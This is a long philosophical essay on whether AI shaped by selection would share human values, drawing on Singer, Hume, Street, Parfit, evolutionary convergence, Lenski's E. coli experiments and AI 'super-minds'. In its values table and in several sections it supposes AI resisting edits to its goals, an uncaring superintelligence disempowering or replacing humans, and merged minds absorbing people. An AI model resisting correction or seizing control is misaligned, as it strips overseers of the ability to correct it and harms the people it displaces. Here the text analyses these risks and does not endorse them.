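Understanding others also helps an agent exploit them, just as a swindler has to know what the victim hopes for. And an agent that uses itself as a model for other minds will predict them badly when they differ from its own. For example, an agent that didn't mind being deleted would wrongly predict that people don't mind dying. Training for accurate prediction would push it to model people separately from itself, which would weaken the connection between its own setbacks and theirs. That connection should last longest between agents that are alike, such as copies.

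*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses a claim by the philosopher David Pearce that pain and pleasure reveal "the world's inbuilt metric of (dis)value". On this view, an advanced AI that examined its own pain would discover that pain is bad. The AI would have to be able to feel pain, and Heylighen argues that current language models can't, because they lack a vulnerable body. Even an AI that did suffer would need a further reason to care about the suffering of others.

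Researchers could test the by-product theory with simple agents that aren't trained on human text. They could select the agents for helping their partners, then introduce a creature that needs help and can never repay it. If the agents helped the creature, and helped it more the more it resembled them, that would be evidence of spillover. If they quickly learned to ignore it, their concern would have been limited to cases where helping was rewarded.

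### Singer's escalator

Singer believes that feeling alone can't explain kindness to strangers, because evolution should have eliminated such an unrewarding feeling. He thinks reasoning widened the circle of concern. He compares reasoning to an escalator because people who take the first step can't know in advance where it will lead. For example, counting objects eventually led people to square roots and prime numbers, which no gene had prepared them for.

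The argument runs as follows:

1. Social animals already help relatives and partners.
2. When they begin to talk, they challenge one another's conduct and have to justify it.
3. A justification must be acceptable to the whole group, so "it benefits me" is not enough.
4. A person who accepts this sees that their own interests count no more than those of others in the group.
5. The same reasoning applies between groups, since "it benefits my society" is no better than "it benefits me".
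6. It also applies to any animal that can suffer or enjoy its life.

Singer expects the standards of rational, social beings anywhere in the universe to tend towards impartiality. As evidence, he points out that Jewish, Confucian and Indian thinkers each arrived at some version of the rule to treat others as you would wish to be treated. He also describes how, in 1790, France stopped confiscating the property of foreigners who died there. It soon limited the change to countries that did the same for French citizens, but this reciprocity was temporary, and France removed the limit in 1819.

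This evidence suggests that impartial ideas don't depend on one culture's texts. But all these thinkers had human feelings to reason from, so they tell us little about minds with a different history. France may also have had commercial reasons to treat foreigners well.

The third step is the most doubtful for an AI. People have to justify themselves to others who can punish or exclude them, but a singleton does not. Justifications can also be impartial in form and still favour whoever offers them. In Singer's example, a warrior claims a larger share of the tribe's nuts because of his skill in battle, and accepts that anyone equally skilled should get as much. A superintelligence could similarly say that resources should go to whoever uses them most efficiently.

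Singer argues that evolution couldn't remove the concern for strangers that reasoning produced without also damaging the ability to reason, which was far too useful to lose. The equation for correlated traits shows how this could work. Suppose reasoning ability and concern for strangers each have a variance of 1, with selection gradients of 0.5 and −0.1. Concern then rises by 0.05 per generation if their covariance is 0.3, even though it lowers fitness, but falls by 0.05 if their covariance is 0.1.

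Singer acknowledges that evolution would break the link if it could do so easily. The link already seems weak in humans, since some swindlers reason brilliantly. It may be even weaker in AI, since Tice and colleagues greatly changed how often their models chose the bad answer to a dilemma, with little effect on the models' abilities.

### Would a better reasoner behave better?

Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. If they are correct, a superintelligence might discover moral truths as it discovers mathematical ones. *Against Coercion* (2026) gives this "a decent chance" of bringing humans and AI into agreement, but notes that nobody has settled what the truths are or how to find them. Disagreement wouldn't show that there are no such truths. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) points out that if humans and AIs agreed on only a few moral statements,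 either side could be badly mistaken.

Many people expect intelligence and morality to go together. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists and intellectuals supported the Nazis. Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, quotes Aaronson's view that anyone who accepts the practical version of the orthogonality thesis can't regard education as a means of moral improvement. But education acts on people who already have some sympathy for others and some wish to be good, so it could improve them without being able to improve a mind that had neither.

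The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other kinds of evidence may depend on each other, citing evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. Dung replies that this concerns what an AI can understand, while the orthogonality thesis is about what it wants. A superintelligence might write the world's best ethics papers and still care only about making paperclips.

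Singer and the realist therefore both need another premise, that recognising a reason moves the agent to act on it. The philosopher David Hume denied this in 1739. He called reason "the slave of the passions" because he thought it can help us work out how to get what we want but can't give us new desires.

Singer thinks Hume was only partly right that reason serves our desires, because using a tool can change what its user wants. People built cars to reach places and then discovered that they enjoyed driving. Similarly, people began to reason impartially to justify themselves and came to prefer acting on their conclusions. Inconsistency makes people uncomfortable, much as hunger does, and they try to get rid of it.

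An AI might also acquire an aversion to inconsistency, since contradictory beliefs lead to mistakes. But this aversion wouldn't necessarily make it kind. Singer admits that someone can pursue self-interest in private and recite impartial principles in public without contradiction. Emotional ties make such a life unpleasant for most people, but an AI may not have those ties. It could also restore consistency by dropping the impartial principles.

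A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates a similar point about prudence. Parfit imagined someone who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) considers a version in which his preferences change at midnight, so when Tuesday comes he bitterly regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that day. His earlier and later selves then have conflicting preferences. A capable planner would have reason to remove the conflict, but it could do so by making itself indifferent to pain during Tuesdays as well.

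### Knowing without caring

Some philosophers think that recognising a moral duty necessarily brings some motivation to act on it, a view called moral internalism. Häggström argues that if this is true, and if moral truths exist and we can know them, a superintelligence must be moral. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards moral realism, and 41% towards internalism. If these opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The true figure is probably lower, because Dung expects realists to reject internalism more often than others do.

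Dung argues that even a strong internalism would not protect anyone. An internalist can accept that a machine could say killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and would conclude only that it had never made a sincere moral judgement. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither in the relevant sense.

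Singer later separated reasons from motives. In an afterword to the 2011 edition of his book, he withdrew part of his original argument. A person's interests are in fact "one among many sets of interests", but it doesn't follow that they are no more important than anyone else's, which is a moral claim. Singer became more open to Parfit's view that there are objective reasons for action, which exist whether or not they move us. For example, someone about to spend a month on a remote island has a reason to get a bad tooth treated first, even if all they want today is to avoid the dentist.

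This makes realism easier to defend but less useful for predicting behavior. If a person can have a decisive reason to visit the dentist without feeling inclined to go, a superintelligence can have a decisive reason to spare us without feeling inclined to.

People sometimes change their deepest goals after reflection, so an AI might too. Dung suggests that an AI's final goals may be more like basic human drives such as hunger, which people don't revise. This is not entirely convincing, since some people starve themselves for a cause. Dung argues more convincingly that reinforcement learning can make a system skilled at pursuing almost any reward, so the process that sets an AI's goals may be independent of its reasoning.

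Reflection could have more effect on an agent whose values are vague or in conflict. Such an agent has to decide what it wants before it can pursue it, so a moral argument might sway it without requiring it to give up a settled goal. But its existing values would still determine which arguments it found persuasive.

### Street's dilemma

Street challenges the idea that reflection leads to moral truth at all. Natural selection has greatly influenced what humans value, and she asks moral realists how this influence relates to the independent moral truths they believe in.

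If selection's influence on our values has no relation to moral truth, our values would match it only by an extraordinary coincidence. If there is a relation, the obvious explanation is that perceiving moral truths helped our ancestors survive. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better. The judgement that we should care for our children led people to care for them, which helped spread their genes whether or not the judgement was true.

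Street argues that we can't rely on reflection to correct selection's influence on our values, because we can test a value only against our other values, and selection influenced those too. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

An AI would face the same problem, with reward in place of reproduction. If training shaped its values without regard to moral truth, reflection would make them more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. The AI might be able to learn from its training records that a faulty grader had produced one of its preferences, but it would still need another preference to judge whether that mattered.

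de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, offer a realist answer. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had found it equally rational to pursue one's own good and the good of all, and despaired of resolving the conflict. They argue that evolution explains the appeal of self-interest, which gives us reason to distrust it. Evolution would not favour equal concern for everyone, so we are more likely to have reached that idea by reason. If they are right, impartial benevolence is the moral view that very different minds are most likely to reach independently.

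*Evolution and impartiality* objects that the same method would also discredit our belief that suffering is bad, since evolution plainly favoured creatures that disliked pain. Without that belief, impartial benevolence would have little content. In *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, Andes (2019) argues that benevolence is open to debunking too. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Crisp (2025) reaches a more sceptical position, partly because equally able thinkers disagree.

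Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends realism by considering both the case where pain is usually bad and the case where it is not. If it is, evolution happened to give us a correct starting belief by making us dislike pain, even though it did not select for true beliefs. If it is not, many of our values are mistaken and a sceptical conclusion is correct. Street's dilemma therefore raises no new problem for realists in either case. But an AI that had never felt pain would not get a correct starting belief in this way.

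*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) discusses another common reply, that Street's argument would also undermine objective reasons for belief. That may be a serious problem for Street, but it doesn't make moral AI more likely. An agent that ignores evidence makes bad predictions and loses to its rivals, but an agent that ignores the suffering of the powerless may be at no disadvantage. Selection can therefore favour sensitivity to evidence without favouring sensitivity to moral reasons.

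### How much would a small difference matter?

Suppose an AI ends up with values slightly different from ours. We can ask whether the difference would disappear if both sides reflected for long enough, and whether any remaining difference would matter once a powerful agent acted on it. The answers are independent. Many starting points might lead to the same values, even if a tiny departure from those values would be disastrous. Or reflection might leave everyone with slightly different values that led to similar outcomes.

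Value fragility is the idea that small differences in values lead to very bad outcomes. Heylighen recounts an example by Yudkowsky in which an AI told to maximise human happiness measures it by counting smiles. A weak AI might tell jokes, but a very powerful one might fill the universe with tiny smiling faces.

Suppose 100 units of effort can be split between comfort and freedom, and people want equal amounts of both. The table shows each split's value to people, as a percentage of the best possible, under two assumptions. In the third column, comfort and freedom are each worthless without the other (the value is the square root of their product). In the last column, each is good by itself, with diminishing returns (the value is the sum of their square roots).

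| What the AI does | Comfort and freedom | Value if people need both | Value if each is good by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares people's values | 50 and 50 | 100% | 100% |
| Cares much less about freedom | 90 and 10 | 60% | 89% |
| Ignores freedom and has full control | 100 and 0 | 0% | 71% |
| Ignores freedom but can shift only 10 units | 60 and 40 | 98% | 99% |

Leaving something out of an AI's values is much worse than giving it too little weight, but only if people need it for everything else to be worthwhile. The AI's power matters at least as much. An AI with limited control that doesn't care about freedom at all does less harm than a much more powerful one that cares about it somewhat.

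Having several powerful AIs would not necessarily help. If none of them valued freedom, they might negotiate a future without it. But if one of them valued it a little and had enough power to insist on some freedom, the result could be much better.

### A superintelligence that owes us nothing

Incentives to cooperate would not protect people from a superintelligence that had no rivals and needed nothing from humans. It might still have compassion, acquired as a by-product at an earlier stage. If it knew every argument above, it would also know where that compassion came from. This knowledge needn't make it stop caring, just as parents don't stop loving their children when they learn about kin selection. If it cared about others for their own sake, it would usually want to go on caring.

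Even slight compassion might be enough for an AI to spare us. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that wanted to use the Sun's energy could leave us our share and lose almost nothing. But an AI that gave no weight to our welfare would have no reason to accept even that loss, and one that cared a little about people might have its own idea of what was good for them.

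If the superintelligence had no compassion, moral argument would probably not give it any. It could understand Singer's escalator argument and see no reason to act on it. The exception is an agent that already wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. It would accept and act on a sound moral argument, so the realist's prediction could come true for this agent. There is no obvious reason for selection to produce such a desire, though human writing contains many examples of it.

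A perfectly impartial agent would not necessarily favour humans. Suppose a digital mind could be as happy as a person on a hundredth of the energy. An agent that simply added up happiness would give the energy to digital minds out of concern for others.

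## How unlike human minds such agents might be

An AI could have a familiar goal but pursue it in unfamiliar ways, and it might not be a single agent in the way a person is. Suppose a future AI runs a hospital and wants patients to recover as much as any good doctor does. It might diagnose them by comparing millions of records in ways no doctor can follow. It might also run as 500 copies that pool their memories every night, which would make it unclear whether the hospital was run by one AI or 500.

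These differences can also occur separately. An AI could have one body, one memory and a very human way of reasoning, yet want only to count grains of sand. Each difference causes its own problems. An AI with alien goals may work against people. One with familiar goals but alien methods may still surprise them, because people predict others by imagining what they themselves would do. If nobody can tell where one agent ends and another begins, it is hard to know who made a promise or whom to blame for breaking it.

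How different evolved AI would be from us depends on how much selection determines the result, compared with a lineage's starting point and accidents along the way. Biologists have argued about this question for decades, and some have tested it.

### Would evolution repeat itself?

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life and, in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would appear even in a million replays. Another palaeontologist, Conway Morris (2010), takes nearly the opposite view in *Evolution* and considers something very like a human "an evolutionary inevitability".

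Conway Morris's evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates both have camera eyes, with a lens that focuses an image on a light-sensitive layer, but their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and had nothing so elaborate. Some single-celled plankton also have a camera eye. *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* mentions Salvini-Plawen and Mayr's estimate that light-sensing organs arose independently between 40 and 65 times. Another of Conway Morris's examples is a single-celled organism that lives in the guts of worms and has evolved to resemble a miniature tapeworm, with attachment structures and segments that break off.

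Similar forms of intelligence have also evolved independently. Crows and apes both make tools, though their lineages split about 300 million years ago and their brains are laid out quite differently. Octopuses solve puzzles with a nervous system that is mostly in their arms.

Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, point out that lists of traits that evolved repeatedly leave out the cases where those traits failed to evolve. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times, but nobody knows how many other predators faced the same conditions and never evolved them. One can just as easily list animals that evolved only once, such as elephants, chameleons, octopuses and humans. New Zealand had no native land mammals apart from bats, and its wildlife did not evolve close substitutes for the missing mammals. Its animals included flightless parrots, giant snails and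 a bat that spends much of its time on the ground.

Two species can also do the same job with different body parts. A woodpecker hammers into dead wood with its beak and pulls out grubs with its long tongue. The aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, gnaws into the wood with its teeth and hooks the grubs out with a long, thin finger. They evolved different methods because their ancestors had different body parts to adapt, including beaks in birds and fingers in primates.

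### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. His laboratory has moved them every day since to fresh flasks containing a little glucose. All twelve populations evolved faster growth and larger cells. Different populations often had mutations in the same genes, but rarely the same mutation.

The flasks also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, one population began to eat it and grew several times larger. None of the others had done so after 65,000 generations.

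The change may have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any flask at any time, or earlier mutations may have prepared this population for it. To find out, Blount and his collaborators revived frozen bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. The abstract reprinted in The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008) reports no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, and none among 9 trillion cells descended from the first 15,000 generations.

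Timing also mattered. Blount and colleagues explain that using citrate would have slightly benefited the ancestor, but bacteria that were better at using glucose were spreading too fast for any citrate user to compete. Citrate use then became harmful in combination with the improvements in glucose use. It became slightly beneficial again only after further mutations, and by then competition had eased enough for citrate users to survive and improve.

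Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute this account. When they gave a different strain of *E. coli* only citrate to eat, it evolved the ability to eat it within 12 to 100 generations. Lenski's strain has a broken gene and needs an additional mutation to compensate. They put the chance of getting both changes at about one in 100 trillion cells, and Lenski's population had produced roughly that many cells by the time it evolved the ability.

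On that estimate, 8.4 trillion ancestral cells would produce fewer than 0.1 citrate users on average, so finding none is unsurprising. But rarity alone doesn't explain why later bacteria were more likely than their ancestors to evolve the ability to use citrate. Minnich and Hovde think all twelve flasks would probably have changed quickly with the other strain. If so, one broken gene in the founding cell delayed the result by 15 years, which is also a case of history making a difference.

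Conway Morris accepts that the outcome depended on chance but calls it "of only parochial relevance", because most other microbes can already use citrate. The disagreement is partly about scale, since citrate use is common across all bacteria but may take decades to evolve in a particular flask, or never evolve there.

Another experiment with Lenski's bacteria shows how selection can erase the effects of history on fitness. Researchers took bacteria from all twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and moved them to a different sugar, maltose. Some initially grew much better on it than others, but 1,000 generations later their fitness was nearly the same, though their genes often still differed. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* describes this as a general pattern in which gains in fitness are predictable but the exact mutations and their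 order usually aren't. Blount and colleagues add that close relatives tend to evolve in similar ways, and that this becomes less likely the longer lineages have been apart.

### From eyes to values

These results suggest that the selection pressures on an evolved agent are a better guide to its abilities than to its values. A value is one way to solve a problem, and other ways may work as well. If cheating is a problem, one lineage might evolve anger at cheats, another might keep a blacklist, and a third might refuse to trade until a neutral party holds the payment. All three would lose less to cheats, but only the first would have anything like a human value.

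If Conway Morris is right about evolution in general, there may be only a few good ways for agents to live together, and AIs would tend to find them from many starting points. On Gould's view, however, small early differences, such as a network's design or the first strategy that happened to work, could influence the values of every later generation.

Octopuses are a useful check on the optimistic view. *Nature < Nurture for AIs* imagined octopuses that had built a civilisation and learned to cooperate. Most real octopuses live alone and die within a few years. A mother guards her eggs and usually dies around the time they hatch, so her young never know her. Octopuses evolved intelligence, but their way of life kept them from developing values such as friendship or a lasting bond between parent and child.

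Relatedness also affects how to interpret evidence from AI. Today's leading language models are closely related, in that they have similar designs and were trained on much of the same human writing. If they all acquired the same value, that shared background might be the reason, as with the related lizards that evolved similar forms on neighbouring Caribbean islands.

### Which human values would still have a purpose?

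One way to compare AI with humans is to ask what made each human value useful to our ancestors, and whether the same condition would hold for an AI that people or other AIs can copy, pause, edit and merge. The explanations of friendship, anger and envy in the table come from Beren Millidge. The others are common evolutionary explanations, some of which are hard to test.

| Human value | What favoured it | Would this hold for an AI? | What an AI might have instead |
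|---|---|---|---|
| Parental love | Children die without years of care | No, a copy is capable from the start | Checks that successors share its goal |
| Fear of death | An animal has one body and no backup | Mostly no, since a stored copy can restart | Care for unsaved memories, and resistance to editing |
| Romantic attachment | Two parents could raise more children than one | No, it can copy itself without a partner | Caution about what it merges with |
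| Disgust | Rotten food and sick people spread disease | Yes, since malicious code and false data also spread | Distrust of unfamiliar files |
| Friendship | Allies help in a crisis | Partly, between agents with different skills or owners | Long partnerships |
| Anger at cheats | Cheats exploit those who never retaliate | Yes, unless agents can inspect one another and prevent cheating | Automatic penalties |
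| Envy | A much stronger individual can ignore everyone else | Yes among rivals, no within a merged agent | Alliances against whoever is ahead |
| Status | High rank brings mates, food and allies | Partly, since users and other agents may choose by reputation | Concern for its ratings |

Human values that depend on bodies and sexual reproduction would lose most of their purpose in such agents. Values that concern dealings with others would keep more of their purpose, as long as there are separate agents to deal with. Disgust is an exception among the bodily values, since it protects the body but also has an obvious use in software.

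Copying and pausing could make an agent's attitude to death very different from a human's. If an agent saves its memories every hour and its machine fails, it loses half an hour of memories on average, so it would have little reason to give up a day's work to save the machine. A pause needn't harm the agent unless it has urgent work or nobody restarts it. Editing could be far more serious, because it could replace the agent's goal overnight. Humans have seldom faced such an abrupt change in their goals, and no human emotion evolved specifically to deal with it.

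The last column describes what an agent might do, which doesn't require it to feel anything or value these things for their own sake. A spam filter, for example, can flag unfamiliar files without feeling disgust. An AI could also acquire a human value from human writing even if the condition that gave rise to it in humans is missing. If acting on that value wasted resources, selection might remove it, as it removed the eyes of some cave fish. If the value did no harm, it could last indefinitely.

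### Minds that merge

Merging threatens even the social values, because an agent has no use for friends or allies if they have all become part of it. Similar mergers have happened several times in the history of life, and biologists call them major evolutionary transitions in individuality. Separate genes joined to form chromosomes, two microbes combined into the complex cell, single cells formed bodies, and solitary insects formed colonies. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* explains that once such a transition is complete, the parts can reproduce only as part of the whole, and selection acts on the whole.

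In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the biologist Paul Rainey describes two main kinds of transition. In a fraternal transition, relatives stay together, as the cells of a body do. In an egalitarian transition, unrelated partners join, as the two microbes did. Copies of one AI could go through something like a fraternal transition, and AIs with different designs and goals could go through something like an egalitarian one.

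Millidge thinks human groups have been limited in size by the difficulty of trusting subordinates, and that AI could remove this limit. A pharaoh needed generals to conquer more land and officials to collect taxes, but a general might make himself pharaoh and the officials might keep the money. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and exchange thoughts with it directly. Millidge suggests that minds could then combine into far larger "super-minds", much as single cells combined into animals. Each part of a super-mind could be as specialised as a liver cell, whereas a person has to be able to do a bit of everything.

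The speed of light would limit how fast a very large mind could think. A signal could cross the Earth in about 0.04 seconds, so a planet-sized mind might still think about as fast as a person. A signal would take about 17 minutes to cross a shell around the Sun as wide as the Earth's orbit, so a mind of that size would think much more slowly.

### What a merged mind would want

If a merged mind forms by agreement, each member needs a reason to join. Millidge therefore expects the merged mind to combine its members' values, and doubts that a mind devoted to paperclips could recruit anyone who didn't care about paperclips. Suppose ten AIs, working alone, can each produce 10 units of what they want, but together they can produce 200. Each AI gains by joining if the merged mind devotes more than 10 of those 200 units, or 5%, to that AI's goal.

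The weight a merged mind gave to each member's values would reflect that member's bargaining power, as it would in the joint successor of two unequal AIs. A person who could produce very little alone would gain from almost any offer, so the merged mind could recruit people while giving their values very little weight. It wouldn't need to offer anything to members who couldn't refuse or leave.

Like any large group of copies, a merged mind would need a defence against parts that multiply at the expense of the rest, a problem Millidge calls "mind cancer". If one copy in a mind of a million defected and the number of defectors doubled every day, they would outnumber the original million after 20 days. If daily inspections removed 60% of the defectors after they doubled, their number would shrink by a fifth each day.

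Bodies have several defences against competition among their own cells. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* lists bottlenecks, policing and a division of labour in reproduction. An animal's bottleneck is the fertilised egg. Every cell descends from it, so the cells start with nearly the same genes and have little to compete over. A merged mind could create a similar bottleneck by regularly restarting all its copies from one carefully checked file.

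The parts of such a mind would need very different values from ours. Damaged cells in a healthy body often destroy themselves, and a cell that fails to die may become a tumour. Similarly, selection on the whole mind would favour components that accept deletion, even if the mind itself tried hard to survive.

Merging might also be temporary. Some slime moulds live as separate cells, gather into a single body to reproduce, and then disperse. AIs that merged for one project and separated afterwards would still need ways to choose partners, divide the results and protect their own goals. More of the conditions that favour social values would therefore remain than if the AIs merged permanently.

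### Could people become parts?

Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg think that humans and AI might together become a new evolutionary individual. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reprints a passage in which they imagine an AI that spreads through a society's institutions without reproducing, learns from people and influences them in turn. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes what they regard as early signs. AI already affects whom people meet, which jobs they get and what education they receive, and people increasingly rely on it to remember and decide things. In the future they imagine, humans would take care of reproduction and energy while AI handled information.

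Humans and AI would form a new individual only if the combination varied, reproduced and passed on its traits. Dependence alone isn't enough, since people also depend on electricity. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) proposes meeting this requirement simply by copying the algorithms from parents' AI devices to their children's. Families whose people and AI worked well together might then have more descendants, who would inherit both the genes and the algorithms.

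This process would be slow because a human generation lasts 25 to 30 years. Developers now replace their models several times a year, so although a child might inherit the family's stored data, the AI using it would have little in common with the one the parents grew up with. Selection on the combination would be weak unless something kept the inherited part stable.

Rainey's later suggestion about businesses is more plausible. Companies compete, but they don't usually produce new companies that resemble them. If an AI contained a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, someone could copy it to a new place, hire new staff and have a very similar company within weeks. Competition would then favour combinations of AI and staff that reproduced well. Rainey expects such companies to select, train and keep people who comply with the AI's routines. Human values might then move closer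 to the AI's.

The complex cell arose from two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey notes that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees the leading role to the lineage that started the process, so humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, with AI in charge. Hochberg doesn't think such a change need be threatening, and observes that in many evolutionary transitions the parts lost their autonomy but formed more complex and stable kinds of life. But that stability benefits the whole, and people, unlike mitochondria, can be unhappy about losing their autonomy.

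A new evolutionary individual might not have a single mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) treats this as a separate question and asks what more a human–AI combination would need to become one thinker. A honeybee colony reproduces as a unit, but this doesn't show that the colony has experiences or beliefs of its own. The humans in such a combination might keep their own thoughts and values while losing much of their power to act on them.

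Szathmáry, who helped develop the theory of major transitions, fears a different outcome. In the statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, he warns of a new "major transition" in which evolvable AI replaces humans or at least dominates them. Replacement would not be a transition in individuality, because humans would not become part of a larger individual. The AI's success would then not depend on human reproduction, so it would have less reason to preserve people than a cell has to preserve its mitochondria.

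### One solution or many?

Millidge regards many human values as solutions that any society of competing agents might discover. Human values might instead be one workable set among many. Honeybees offer some support for both views. Workers sometimes lay eggs, and other workers usually eat them, which keeps most of the colony's effort on the queen's offspring. So policing cheats evolved in a lineage very distant from ours, but bees seem to do it without friendship, a sense of justice or anything we would recognise as indignation.

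Present evidence suggests that advanced AIs will probably face the same problems as humans and develop the same general types of solution, but are unlikely to have human feelings. Selection favours conduct, such as conditional cooperation, more reliably than any feeling behind it. Even conduct can vary, since the language models that Vallinder and Hughes tested differed in generosity under the same selection rule.

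A version of Blount's replay experiment could test this better. Developers already save copies of a network during training, much as Lenski's laboratory freezes bacteria. Researchers could start many populations of agents with different designs and no human text, and place them in a world where they depended on one another but could also cheat. They could save each population at regular intervals, then restart it from many of the saved points.

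If most populations came to value their partners for their own sake, wherever the replay started, that would be evidence that human values are widely shared solutions. If populations under the same pressure settled on different lasting values, or if concern for partners returned only in replays that began late in one population's history, that would be evidence that human values are one set among many.

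Researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as the same value. Birds, bats and insects all fly, but their wings differ so much that one biologist may call them convergent and another may not. The researchers would also have to count the populations in which the value never appeared, and check whether agents kept helping a partner after that partner stopped being useful.
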